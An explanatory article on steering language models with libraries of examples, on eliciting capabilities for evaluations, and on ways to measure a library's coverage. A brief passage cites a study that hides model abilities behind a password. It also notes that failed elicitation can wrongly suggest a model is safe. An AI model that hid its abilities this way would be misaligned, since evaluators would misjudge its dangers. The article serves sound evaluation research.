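# Coverage limits of example-based steering and the interpretation of failed capability elicitation

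## What are steering, elicitation and coverage?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The function takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A sampling step picks one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The same trained model can produce very different text depending on its input and on what happens to its intermediate values during the computation.

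Steering means changing a trained model's behavior by altering its input or internal activations, without retraining it. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance on a task, usually to learn what the model can do. Many methods for both use a stored collection of examples, and coverage is the extent to which those examples represent the behaviors someone wants from the model.

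### Four ways to influence a model

The simplest way to steer a model is to give it an instruction. For example, a user who wants short answers can write "answer in one or two words" above the question. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and it works only to the extent that training has already linked such wording to the desired behaviour.

Examples in the prompt can do the same thing, a technique called few-shot prompting. IBM's demonstration notebook *Few-shot steering of model behavior* applies it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. When asked how many ounces are in a pint, the unaided model replies with a full sentence. The notebook then adds sample questions to the prompt with terse answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and wordy answers to similar questions as examples of what to avoid. The model now replies "16". This single question illustrates the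 method but doesn't measure how well it works. The notebook keeps a pool of 32 examples of each kind and draws twelve of each at random, while other systems select the stored examples most similar to the request.

A more invasive method works on the activations. A model processes text in a few dozen successive layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token: 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B Chat. Activation steering adds a second list to the first:

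h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token position, v is the steering vector, a list of the same length, and α is a number that sets how hard to push and whether to push along v or against it. The altered list h' then goes to the next layer. This method rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of their activations.

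The vector usually comes from examples too. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied a common recipe called Contrastive Activation Addition. It starts from N prompts, each with two opposed answers, say one that flatters the user's opinion and one that does not. The experimenter runs both answers through the model, records the activations at the answer, subtracts one list from the other and averages over all the pairs:

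v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and two pairs gave the differences (0.4, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.0). Their average, v, is (0.5, −0.1). With α = 2, adding αv to an activation of (1.0, 3.0) gives (2.0, 2.8). Quirks of single pairs tend to cancel in the average, while consistent differences between the two kinds of answer remain. Raj used between 204 and 900 pairs for each behaviour, and rescaled the vectors at each layer to a common length before adding them. Because steering vectors are computed from examples, a library of them has the same gaps as the examples.

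Steering has side effects. Across four models and seven behaviours, Raj looked for settings that shifted the behaviour without lowering the score on any of three general benchmarks by more than a fixed number of percentage points, then checked the chosen settings on fresh data. With a limit of one point, 37.5% of them still shifted the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share was 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five. Effects in multiple-choice tests also carried over unevenly to free text. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report that activation steering often does worse than prompting. They attribute part of the difference to prompts acting strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce.

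Fine-tuning continues training on new examples and so changes the model's weights. Usage differs on whether this is steering. In *AI Steerability 360*, a software toolkit from IBM Research, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) apply the word to "any lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior". They sort methods by whether they act on the input, the weights or architecture, the activations, or the step that picks output tokens, so fine-tuning counts as one kind of steering. A narrower sense that excludes fine-tuning is more useful for asking what an existing model can do, because fine-tuning strictly speaking produces a second model. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin take that view in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, but they add that if a very small amount of fine-tuning is enough to make a model succeed, this is indirect evidence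 that the original could already do the task.

### Steering for a behaviour, elicitation for a finding

People use these tools for two different purposes. One is to produce a particular behaviour, and anyone reading the output can see whether that worked. In one demonstration, Miehling and colleagues had a user introduce herself as a renowned researcher with firm views and ask Llama 2 7B Chat whether it agreed with a claim about her field. The model agreed, citing her profile. When they subtracted a sycophancy vector from its activations, it gave a more balanced answer and took no side.

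The purpose of elicitation is to learn about the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning is also an elicitation technique, however one defines steering. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists it alongside prompt optimisation and tools. Steering vectors can also be used to learn about a model. Cyberey and colleagues shift a model's internal representation of gender while it rates loan applicants,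 and check whether the rating changes.

Failure has different consequences for steering and elicitation. Someone who wants terse answers and gets long ones can try another prompt. An evaluator who gets a low score when testing whether a model can do a task can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacks the ability or the elicitation failed. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the performance better elicitation would have obtained, can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which, on certain tasks for autonomous agents, the choice of elicitation made much more difference than the choice of model version. The paper concludes that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a test configuration. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that hides abilities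 in models behind a password to see which techniques recover them, points to numerous cases in which people elicited unsuspected capabilities from models, sometimes long after release.

### A phrasebook and its gaps

A visitor abroad who does not speak the language carries a phrasebook with phrases for the restaurant but none for the doctor. In this analogy, a target is anything the visitor may want from local people, such as a table, the bill or a bandage. For a language model, a target is a behaviour, a property of its output or a level of performance on a task. An exemplar is an entry in the book, which pairs a situation with a phrase that fits it. The example library is the whole book.

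Coverage is the share of relevant targets that lie close enough to some entry in the library for the method to work. It therefore depends on which targets are relevant and how the library is used, as well as on what the library contains. For example, a phrasebook may cover almost everything a visitor needs to say on an evening out, but very little of what they need during a week with a sick child. A visitor who knows a little grammar can also say more with the same phrasebook than one who can only read the phrases aloud.

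If the book has "a table for two" and "a table for six", the visitor can probably ask for a table for four. This is interpolation, which means reaching a target that lies between known examples. Extrapolation means reaching a target beyond them, such as asking a pharmacist for something against a fever using only restaurant phrases. Chapter headings don't reliably show which of the two a request requires. "I am allergic to nuts" is in the restaurant chapter, but only one word has to change to make "I am allergic to penicillin", while a complaint about a wrong restaurant bill may need words that no entry contains.

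A held-out target is one that the builders left out when they made the library or tuned the method, often so they could test it later. If they cover up "a table for four" and the visitor still gets the table, they have tested interpolation and learned little about the pharmacy. The same distinction applies to the IBM pool, whose 32 questions all have a short factual answer, such as a number, a name or a chemical symbol. A question about how many sides an octagon has would be new but similar to these, while a request for advice on a quarrel with a landlord would be very different. Only a test can show whether the terse style carries over to that request.

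### Capability, competence and performance

Elicitation can miss a capability only if the model has it. A definition of capability therefore has to allow for a model that can do a task but does not do it when tested.

Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human ability to say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that a model has intentions. A model "tries" to add two numbers when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at addition. They propose a behavioural test for this, in which the output should change if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not if "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to always output 57 will answer 23 + 34 correctly but fail this test, so its answer is no evidence that it can add. The full definition requires only that the model reliably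 succeed when it "tries" under at least one set of background conditions, such as prompt format and sampling settings.

The account separates competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he gets some wrong, but he still has the skill. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adopt both the definition and the corollary that failure in performance need not mean that the competence is absent. A single failure is even weaker evidence, because it may come from ambiguous wording or from a program that misreads the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats such a failure as an observation, not yet a diagnosis.

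On Harding and Sharadin's account, examples in a prompt help get the model to attempt the intended task rather than some other one. Prompting a model to reason step by step instead raises its chance of success once it makes the attempt. Training on human preferences, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly lowers the chance of an attempt and leaves the ability in place. Harding and Sharadin concede a problem with this account. If such training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt the task, most people would say that the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest adding a requirement that some action that would lead to success be practically available to the model.

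Other definitions are easier to apply. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) equates capability with what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which makes it directly observable. But under this definition a better protocol reveals a different capability, not more of the same one, so the definition can't capture the elicitation gap. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two more options. One is to claim a capability only over a specified set of inputs. The other is to look for a circuit inside the model that computes the function, whether or not the circuit is ever active. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only by training. Capabilities that appear after light fine-tuning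 are hard to classify this way. For safety questions, it seems wiser to count what modest training brings out as something the model could do, since anyone who has the weights can do the training.

This matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for instance by aiding cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. As *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes, evaluators typically start from a threat, identify the abilities a model would need first, design safer proxy tasks for those abilities, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model fails, the failure may be used to argue that it is safe. However, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

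An evaluator who relies on a library is like a visitor who wants to know whether a stranger can treat a wound, but whose phrasebook only has phrases about food. The visitor will get replies about food whether or not the stranger is a surgeon. Similarly, when a library-based method fails at a target that nobody had tested, the failure alone doesn't show whether the limit is in the library or in the model.

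## How does steering with a library of examples work?

*ELICIT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) presents a system with four separable parts: a set of stored vectors, a retriever that chooses among them, a threshold below which the system does not intervene, and a rule for changing the activations. Most later systems differ from ELICIT in one or two of these parts.

### Building the library

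ELICIT uses task vectors, which are simpler than the contrastive vectors described above because building them involves no subtraction. For the task of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, the prompt contains 16 randomly chosen solved examples followed by one sentence without its answer. At the last token of this prompt, just before the model answers, its activations carry information about the kind of answer that should come next. ELICIT saves those activations at every layer. Adding them later, while the model processes a question without examples, can partly substitute for the 16 examples.

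Wang and colleagues made ten such prompts for each of 20 tasks, which gives 200 entries per model. The tasks are all classification or multiple-choice and fall into five groups: language understanding, reasoning, general knowledge, mathematics and safety. The safety group tests social bias and everyday ethical judgement, not dangerous capabilities.

The builders also have to choose a layer for each task. They add the vector at one layer at a time while the model answers validation questions, which are separate from the test questions, and record the layer that gives the highest accuracy. On Llama 3 8B, a middle layer worked best for school science questions and a later one for film reviews. Each library entry therefore consists of a prompt, its vector and its best layer. This procedure needs questions with known answers, so a task without them can't enter the library this way.

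ELICIT adds the task vector at the chosen layer with a strength α of 2. Wang and colleagues also tried other strengths, and tried replacing the activations with the vector. Stronger interventions raised accuracy on the tasks but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and a strength of 2 was a workable compromise. When the 16 examples were chosen for variety instead of at random, Llama 3 8B gained 4.5 percentage points in language understanding but lost 5.9 in general knowledge.

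### Matching a query to an entry

The user doesn't say which task a question belongs to, so the retriever has to identify it. ELICIT's retriever is a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model that turns text into numerical representations. Wang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of a question and a stored prompt to tell whether the two came from the same task. It scores each new question against each of the 200 stored prompts. If the highest score is below the threshold, the model answers without intervention. If it is above, ELICIT takes the ten top-ranked vectors and intervenes at the layer recorded as best for most of them.

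Setting the threshold means trading off recall, the share of matching pairs that score above it, against precision, the share of pairs above it that match. A low threshold finds nearly every match but also lets in vectors from the wrong tasks. Wang and colleagues set the threshold where recall on validation data was 0.8.

The area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance over all thresholds, with 1 as the best possible value. The trained retriever reached 0.96. Plain similarity between the query's representation and the stored vectors, measured in three ways, reached at most 0.28, so looking for the nearest vector would have been a poor way to search this library. However, the retriever was trained on pairs from the same 20 tasks. Its score therefore doesn't show how well it would find a useful neighbour for a new kind of task.

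The threshold matters little when the library has an entry for every query, but much more when the library is a poor match. With all 20 tasks in the library, removing the threshold changed Llama 3 8B's average validation accuracy only from 45.3% to 45.2%. When Wang and colleagues used a library with only mathematics vectors and forced the top-ranked ones onto every query, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 28.8% to 15.7% in language understanding and from 58.8% to 47.8% in general knowledge.

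### What the vectors gained

The main test used 100 questions per task and was repeated with three random seeds. Many queries were worded differently from the examples in the library. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small and weak by current standards, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

| Model | No examples | ELICIT | 16 examples in the prompt |
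|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 43.7% | 53.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24.6% | 32.7% | 24.7% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 21.7% | 34.5% | 31.3% |

On Llama 3 8B, the vectors delivered about half of the improvement that examples in the prompt did. The comparison favours the prompt in one respect, since its writer has to know the task and pick matching examples, while ELICIT works this out from the query. ELICIT also used far fewer tokens, about 124 per query to Mistral compared with 2,161 with 16 examples in the prompt. But the vectors still missed more than ten points of Llama's performance, even though all these tasks were in the library, so relying on them can underestimate what a model can do.

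The gains also differ in kind. In mathematics, Mistral went from 2.8% to 20.3%. Blind guessing would score around 15%, because one of the two mathematics tests has five options per question and the other has up to ten. The score of 2.8% therefore suggests that the model without steering mostly failed to give a usable answer, and 20.3% is only a little better than guessing. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the vector probably got the model to attempt the task, without showing much mathematical competence. This reading fits the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama 3 8B rose only from 30.4% to 32.4%.

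### Retrieving examples into the prompt

An older way to use a library leaves the activations alone and copies stored examples into the prompt, with a fresh selection for each query. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (2021) compared several ways of making that selection, among them BM25, a formula from search engines that scores texts by the words they share with a query. In the notation of *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), the score of a stored example x for a query q is:

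score(q, x) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, x)(k₁ + 1) / [f(t, x) + k₁(1 − b + b·|x|/avgdl)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for words that few stored examples contain, f(t, x) is the number of times the word occurs in the example, |x| is the example's length and avgdl is the average length. The constant k₁ controls how much repetition matters, and b controls how much length matters. With k₁ = 1.5 and an example of average length, a word that occurs once contributes 1 times its weight, a word that occurs twice contributes 1.43 times, and further repetitions never bring the contribution above 2.5 times. A word that doesn't occur contributes nothing, even if the example has a synonym. If a query asks about ounces in a pint, for instance, the score of a stored example about "converting units of volume" doesn't rise because the topics are related.

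The alternative is dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers and the system picks examples whose lists point in a similar direction, so it can match paraphrases. *Dr.ICL* (2023) describes BM25 as lacking an understanding of context, which dense retrieval partly supplies, though it takes more computation. The practical difference is often small. A survey, *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024), reports a comparison over five tasks in which the two methods' averages were within 0.5% of each other. BM25 did better at turning sentences into formal queries, and dense retrieval at judging sentiment. The survey also cites tasks, including commonsense reasoning, on which retrieved examples made performance worse.

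Wang and colleagues used BM25 to retrieve examples from the same pool they had used to build ELICIT's library. On Llama 3 8B, retrieval averaged 55.8%, slightly more than 16 random examples from the correct task, although BM25 had no information about which task was correct. Retrieval did better than the random examples on reasoning (68.8% against 56.0%) but worse on safety (56.7% against 62.1%). Applying ELICIT's vectors on top of the retrieved examples raised Pythia's score from 22.1% to 28.3% but lowered Llama's from 55.8% to 53.1%.

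An example can share many words with a query and still be a poor guide to answering it, which helps explain these results. *Dr.ICL* therefore describes a way to train a retriever on usefulness instead of similarity. A simple retriever first proposes perhaps 100 candidates. A language model then computes how probable the correct answer is when each candidate precedes the question, and the new retriever is trained to favor the candidates that made it more probable. Like ELICIT's choice of layer, this requires questions with known answers.

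### Making the vector depend on the input

*Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the steering vector every few tokens, whereas ELICIT chooses one once per query. Its library, called an episodic memory, holds pairs of sentences, such as an informal sentence and its formal rewrite. Each pair's vector is the activations for the rewrite minus those for the original. Given a new sentence, the method ranks the stored originals by BM25 and by dense similarity, then merges the two rankings. As the model writes, the method compares the text so far with the beginnings of the stored rewrites and averages the vectors of the closest ones.

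It then mixes this local average with a global vector made from the whole library:

v = (1 − δ)·v_memory + δ·v_global

The weight δ is meant to measure the memory's uncertainty about the current input. Do and colleagues compute it from the distances between the input and stored sentences, as the mean distance minus the smallest, divided by the largest minus the smallest. Distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give δ = 0.5, and so do distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The formula reflects whether some entries are much closer than others but not whether all are far away, so it can't detect a gap in the library. And when δ is high, the method falls back on a vector made from the same examples.

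The method works well within the range of its examples. Llama 2 7B was asked to rewrite informal sentences about family and relationships in a formal style. It succeeded in 39.8% of cases without steering, 66.0% with 10 stored pairs and 85.0% with 100. With 10 pairs, the global vector alone reached 50.3% and the local average alone 63.8%. Do and colleagues say the larger library does better because it is more likely to contain a close neighbour.

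*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the stored activations before any query arrives. It starts with activations for desired responses, such as true answers, and undesired ones, such as false answers. A standard clustering algorithm sorts each set into the same number of groups, between two and six. The method then pairs every undesired group with a desired one, choosing the pairing whose directions agree best, and each pair gives one steering vector. During generation, one version applies the vector of the group whose centre is nearest to the current activation. Another applies the vector best aligned with that activation.

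IDEEA uses several vectors because a concept may not occupy a single region. A model can be truthful by asserting a fact, hedging or declining to comment, and one average direction may push every input toward the same option. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the main score rewards answers that are both true and informative. Across six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the nearest-cluster version raised this score by an average of 28.5% relative to the unsteered models, and the alignment version raised it by 34.2%. A standard method with one fixed direction at each point of intervention raised it by 16.2%. But IDEEA has no equivalent of ELICIT's threshold, so it steers every input, even when the nearest cluster is far away.

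### Scaling the push by distance

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, supply the missing check. They note that several earlier methods adapt the vector to the input but that none tests whether the stored data support steering that input at all. Besides a steering method of their own, they describe a gate that works with other people's methods. It multiplies the intervention by a number between 0 and 1:

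g(x) = 1 / [1 + (ρ(x)/ρ_ref)^γ]

Here ρ(x) is the distance from the activation at the end of the prompt to its 32nd nearest neighbour among the stored undesired samples. The reference distance ρ_ref is, by default, the 98th percentile of the same distance measured among the stored samples themselves. The exponent γ is 200, which makes the gate almost a switch. An input at the reference distance gets half the intervention (g = 0.5), one 2% closer gets about 98%, and one 2% farther away gets about 2%.

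The gate reduces the damage that steering does to performance on other tasks. Dalili and colleagues fitted steering methods on TruthfulQA and then tested the steered model on other kinds of questions. Contrastive Activation Addition raised the TruthfulQA score of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.0% to 61.0%, but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 48.7% to 15.8%. With the gate, GSM8K accuracy was 48.9%, and the TruthfulQA score was 58.6%, 2.4 points lower than without the gate.

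The results were sensitive to the distance cutoff. With Dalili and colleagues' own steering method on the same model, raising the cutoff from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the reference distances lifted the TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral 7B, the default cutoff was too strict, and the gate blocked much of the steering on TruthfulQA itself. The score there was 42.7% at the 98th percentile and 59.5% at the 99.5th. The problem arises partly because the reference distances come from activations for questions with answers, while the gate measures prompts that have no answer yet. The steering method's main gate compares prompts with prompts and changes more gradually. However, the GSM8K prompts also had a different format from the TruthfulQA prompts, so a large distance may partly reflect format rather than subject matter.

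A gate of this kind makes a library safer to use, but it doesn't widen the range of inputs the library can steer. It leaves the model unchanged on inputs far from the library's examples. This is right for a chatbot, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know what the model could have done on those inputs.

### Where the chain can break

Suppose someone asks a model steered by ELICIT, "The rent was due ten days before 3 March 2024. What date was that?" The correct answer is 22 February, because 2024 was a leap year, but the model gets it wrong. The process may have failed in any of four places.

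**The library may have no suitable exemplar.** ELICIT's library covers 20 tasks, including working out dates. If that task were missing, the best match for a date question might be a mathematics word problem with a low score. ELICIT would then apply no vector, so a wrong answer would come from the unaided model. IDEEA would still apply some cluster's vector. Wang and colleagues found that vectors from other tasks sometimes help on tasks missing from ELICIT's library, so a suitable exemplar need not come from the same task.

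**The retriever may miss a suitable exemplar that is in the library.** Because the query mentions rent, BM25 might rank a stored problem about a landlord's income above one about calendars. ELICIT's classifier also makes mistakes. At a recall of 0.8, it misses a fifth of the matching pairs in the validation data, although a query gets no help only if its highest-scoring match falls below the threshold. When that happens, an evaluator who looks only at the system's log would see a low top score and no intervention, just as if the library had no date task. The evaluator would have to look through the library to tell the two cases apart.

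**The retrieved exemplar may fail to steer the model.** ELICIT might find the date task and add its vector, and the model might still reply with a remark about rent. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured how common such failures are. They steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, which produced 1.4 million outputs, and had another model sort the results. Some outputs were under-steered, meaning the concept didn't appear, and others were over-steered, meaning the answer stopped making sense, for instance by turning into a string of emojis. Between 11% and 23% of the outputs succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures average over strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-tuned strength would do better, but the range of strengths that works differs widely between concepts.

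Steering in that study worked worst for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Chat models can generally produce both when a user asks for them, so the steering vectors probably failed to elicit an ability the models have. Fan and colleagues also found that activations during the first few tokens predict fairly well whether an attempt will under-steer, succeed or over-steer, which could let an evaluator spot this kind of failure early.

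Some tasks may not fit into a single vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all those in the prompt. In their simplified model, a prediction from one demonstration (x, y) is always a multiple of y, and the query affects only its size and sign. Such a predictor can't represent a task in which different inputs need answers in several independent directions. Dong and colleagues constructed one-to-one mapping tasks that it provably can't represent, and task vectors also failed on these tasks in real language models. Injecting several vectors into a prompt that also contained examples improved results on a range of tasks.

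**The vector may steer the model, but the model may still be unable to do the task.** In this case, the model recognises a date question and counts back ten days, but it misses the leap day and replies "21 February". Of the four failures, only this one comes from a limit in the model's ability.

These possibilities compound. Suppose a model can do a task with help but not without it. If the library has a suitable example in 90% of cases, the retriever finds it in 90% of those, and the vector works in 90% of the cases where the example is found, the method succeeds in only about 73% of cases, even though the model could do the task with help in all of them.

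The output doesn't always show which step failed. An answer about rent suggests that the model never attempted the task, while "21 February" suggests that it did. But "21 February" could also come from a vector that conveyed the general task but too little of its detail. Llama 3 8B answered many more questions correctly with 16 examples in its prompt than with vectors made from such prompts. Before concluding that the model can't handle leap years, an evaluator could at least put the stored date examples into the prompt and ask again.

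## How can the coverage of a library be measured?

Coverage measures differ in which targets they count and in their criteria for when an exemplar is close enough to a target, so the same library can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Distance to the nearest exemplar

The most direct measure treats every target and every exemplar as a point, for instance by using the lists of numbers that a dense retriever produces. The distance from a target t to the library X is its distance to the nearest exemplar:

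d(t) = min dist(t, x), over all x in X

Each target has its own d(t), so measuring the coverage of the whole library requires summarising these distances. One option is the largest distance, called the fill distance (Climaco and Garcke, 2023, *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*) or the covering radius. If it is 0.3, every target has an exemplar at most 0.3 away. Other options are the average distance and the share of targets within a chosen cutoff of an exemplar.

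Average distance, maximum distance and the share of targets within a cutoff can rank two libraries in opposite orders. Suppose five targets lie at distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 from library A, while all five lie 0.5 from library B. Library A has the smaller average (0.4 against 0.5), but B has the smaller maximum (0.5 against 1.4). A covers 80% of the targets at a cutoff of either 0.3 or 0.6, while B covers none at 0.3 and all of them at 0.6.

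The largest distance depends only on where the points are, so a builder can reduce it before testing any targets. Farthest point sampling starts from a random target and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. The resulting largest distance is at most twice the smallest possible for that number of points. Climaco and Garcke used this procedure to choose training data for models that predict numerical quantities. It greatly reduced the models' largest errors, but in some examples the average error was hardly better than with random selection.

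A strict version of the cutoff counts an exemplar only if it matches the target exactly in some respect. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to power grids. Its method estimates how long a grid can withstand a fault by looking up simulations of similar grid states. It considers only states with exactly the same pattern of switched lines, and gives no answer if there are none. The archive covered 99.9996% of about a million cases on a synthetic grid whose switching pattern never changed, and 73.47% of 322,823 cases in seven months of data from the Slovenian transmission grid.

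The Slovenian figure fell to 56.34% when the method could use only states recorded before the query. When Cerar and colleagues froze the archive at a given date, at most 2.84% of later states had a match. Coverage can therefore fall quickly when new kinds of targets arrive. The exact-match rule also excludes near-identical patterns that might have worked well enough. Cerar and colleagues also note that coverage does not show whether an uncovered case is safe.

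### From distance to expected success

To turn a distance into a statement about success, one has to assume that success changes gradually. Let s(x) be the success rate at an exemplar and s(t) the rate at a target. If success never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then

s(t) ≥ s(x) − L · dist(t, x)

Suppose steering succeeds 90% of the time at the exemplar and L is 0.5. At distance 1, the target's success rate must be at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. At distance 2, the formula gives 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, which rules nothing out because a success rate can't be below zero. Steering might work every time at that target, or never.

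L is hard to find because tests can only show that it is at least a certain size. If two targets 0.2 apart have success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, L must be at least 2, and an untested pair might require a larger value. A single pair of nearby targets with very different success rates can make the bound useless. For example, a model that doesn't account for leap years will fail when asked for the date ten days before 3 March 2024 but succeed when asked the same question about 2023, although the two questions differ by only one character. If their distance is 0.1 and the success rates are 0 and 1, L is at least 10, and a bound that starts from 0.9 falls to zero at a distance of 0.09.

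Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this kind for image classifiers, to help decide which images people should label before training. The gap between the classifier's average error on all the images and its average error on the labelled ones is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the total number of images grows. The theorem assumes that errors and class probabilities change smoothly from image to image, and that the classifier makes no errors on the labelled images. Labelling another image lowers the bound only if it reduces the radius.

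Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, examined when such a bound is informative. If every image has one correct label, the radius must be smaller than the shortest distance between two images of different classes, divided by the number of classes. A tighter argument removes the division, but the radius must still be smaller than that shortest distance. Every image's nearest labelled neighbour then has the correct label, so copying that label would produce no errors.

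In Equilbey's experiments on two collections of digit images, the bounds that did not use the labels of the whole collection were never informative, and a smaller radius did not consistently correspond to a smaller gap. Choosing images to reduce the average distance gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random. It also gave higher purity, which is the share of images whose nearest labelled neighbour belongs to the same class. For an example library, the corresponding figure would be how often the nearest exemplar indicates the right kind of steering, but nobody can calculate that from positions alone. These results concern classifiers trained on the chosen images, so they apply to steering only by analogy. They suggest that a builder should test whether distance correlates with success before relying on it.

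Distance can also overstate the risk of failure. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an exact formula generates the data. Recovering the formula was enough to settle 56.3% of the queries far from the training data, but distance-based measures ranked those queries as the most uncertain. A model that has learned a general rule may not need a nearby example.

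### Combinations of attributes

Another approach is to divide the targets into cells and count how many cells contain an exemplar. Suppose a builder describes a piece of writing by three attributes, say formality, length and reading difficulty, with five levels each. That gives 5³ = 125 cells. With six attributes there are 5⁶ = 15,625. A library of 200 exemplars could cover all 125 cells, but at most 1.3% of the 15,625.

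The same growth appears without cells when a smoothly curved function is approximated with flat pieces, as many neural networks do. By Rocha and colleagues' rule, keeping the error below ε in d dimensions takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 pieces in three dimensions and a million in six.

Counting cells may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that each combination needs its own exemplar. For six attributes with five levels each, five well-chosen exemplars can show every level of every attribute once, and 25 can show every pairing of levels for any two attributes. The 25-exemplar library covers 100% of the levels, 100% of the pairs and 0.16% of the cells. Coverage of levels is the relevant measure if making a text more formal works the same way at every length and reading level, but if the attributes interact, the library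 has many gaps.

### The convex hull

The most common formal definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull. A point is in the convex hull of a set if it is a weighted average of points in the set, with no negative weights. For three exemplars on a flat map, the hull is the triangle with those exemplars as its corners. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls it interpolation when a new point falls inside or on the edge of the hull, and extrapolation when it falls outside.

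With many dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the hull of the examples. To be inside, a point must at least stay within the examples' range on every attribute. With 200 random examples and one attribute, the probability of this is 199/201, or about 99%. With 100 independent attributes, it drops to (199/201)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The hull is far smaller than the box these ranges form, so the chance of falling inside the hull is much lower. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball, in which the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

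Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They used a trained network to represent each image by 512 numbers, then selected some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, between 90% and 95% of test images were in the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With 20, the share was between 21% and 52%, and with 30 it was between 0% and 14%. Image classifiers still do well on test images outside the hull, so the researchers conclude that being outside it does not indicate poor performance.

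Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that earlier work measured hull membership in the wrong space. If two examples are a quarter of the way around a circle from each other, a point halfway along the arc is between them on the circle, but it is not on the straight line that forms their hull. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to four or eight, with little loss of accuracy, and most test images then fell inside the hull of the training examples. But even there, hull membership showed no obvious relation to accuracy, and closeness to training examples was a better guide.

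Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) report a case of the same mismatch in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*. They replaced test images with the nearest points in the convex hull of the training set, which turned extrapolation into interpolation. The classifier's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, because the replacements were often blurred mixtures that even people would struggle to recognise.

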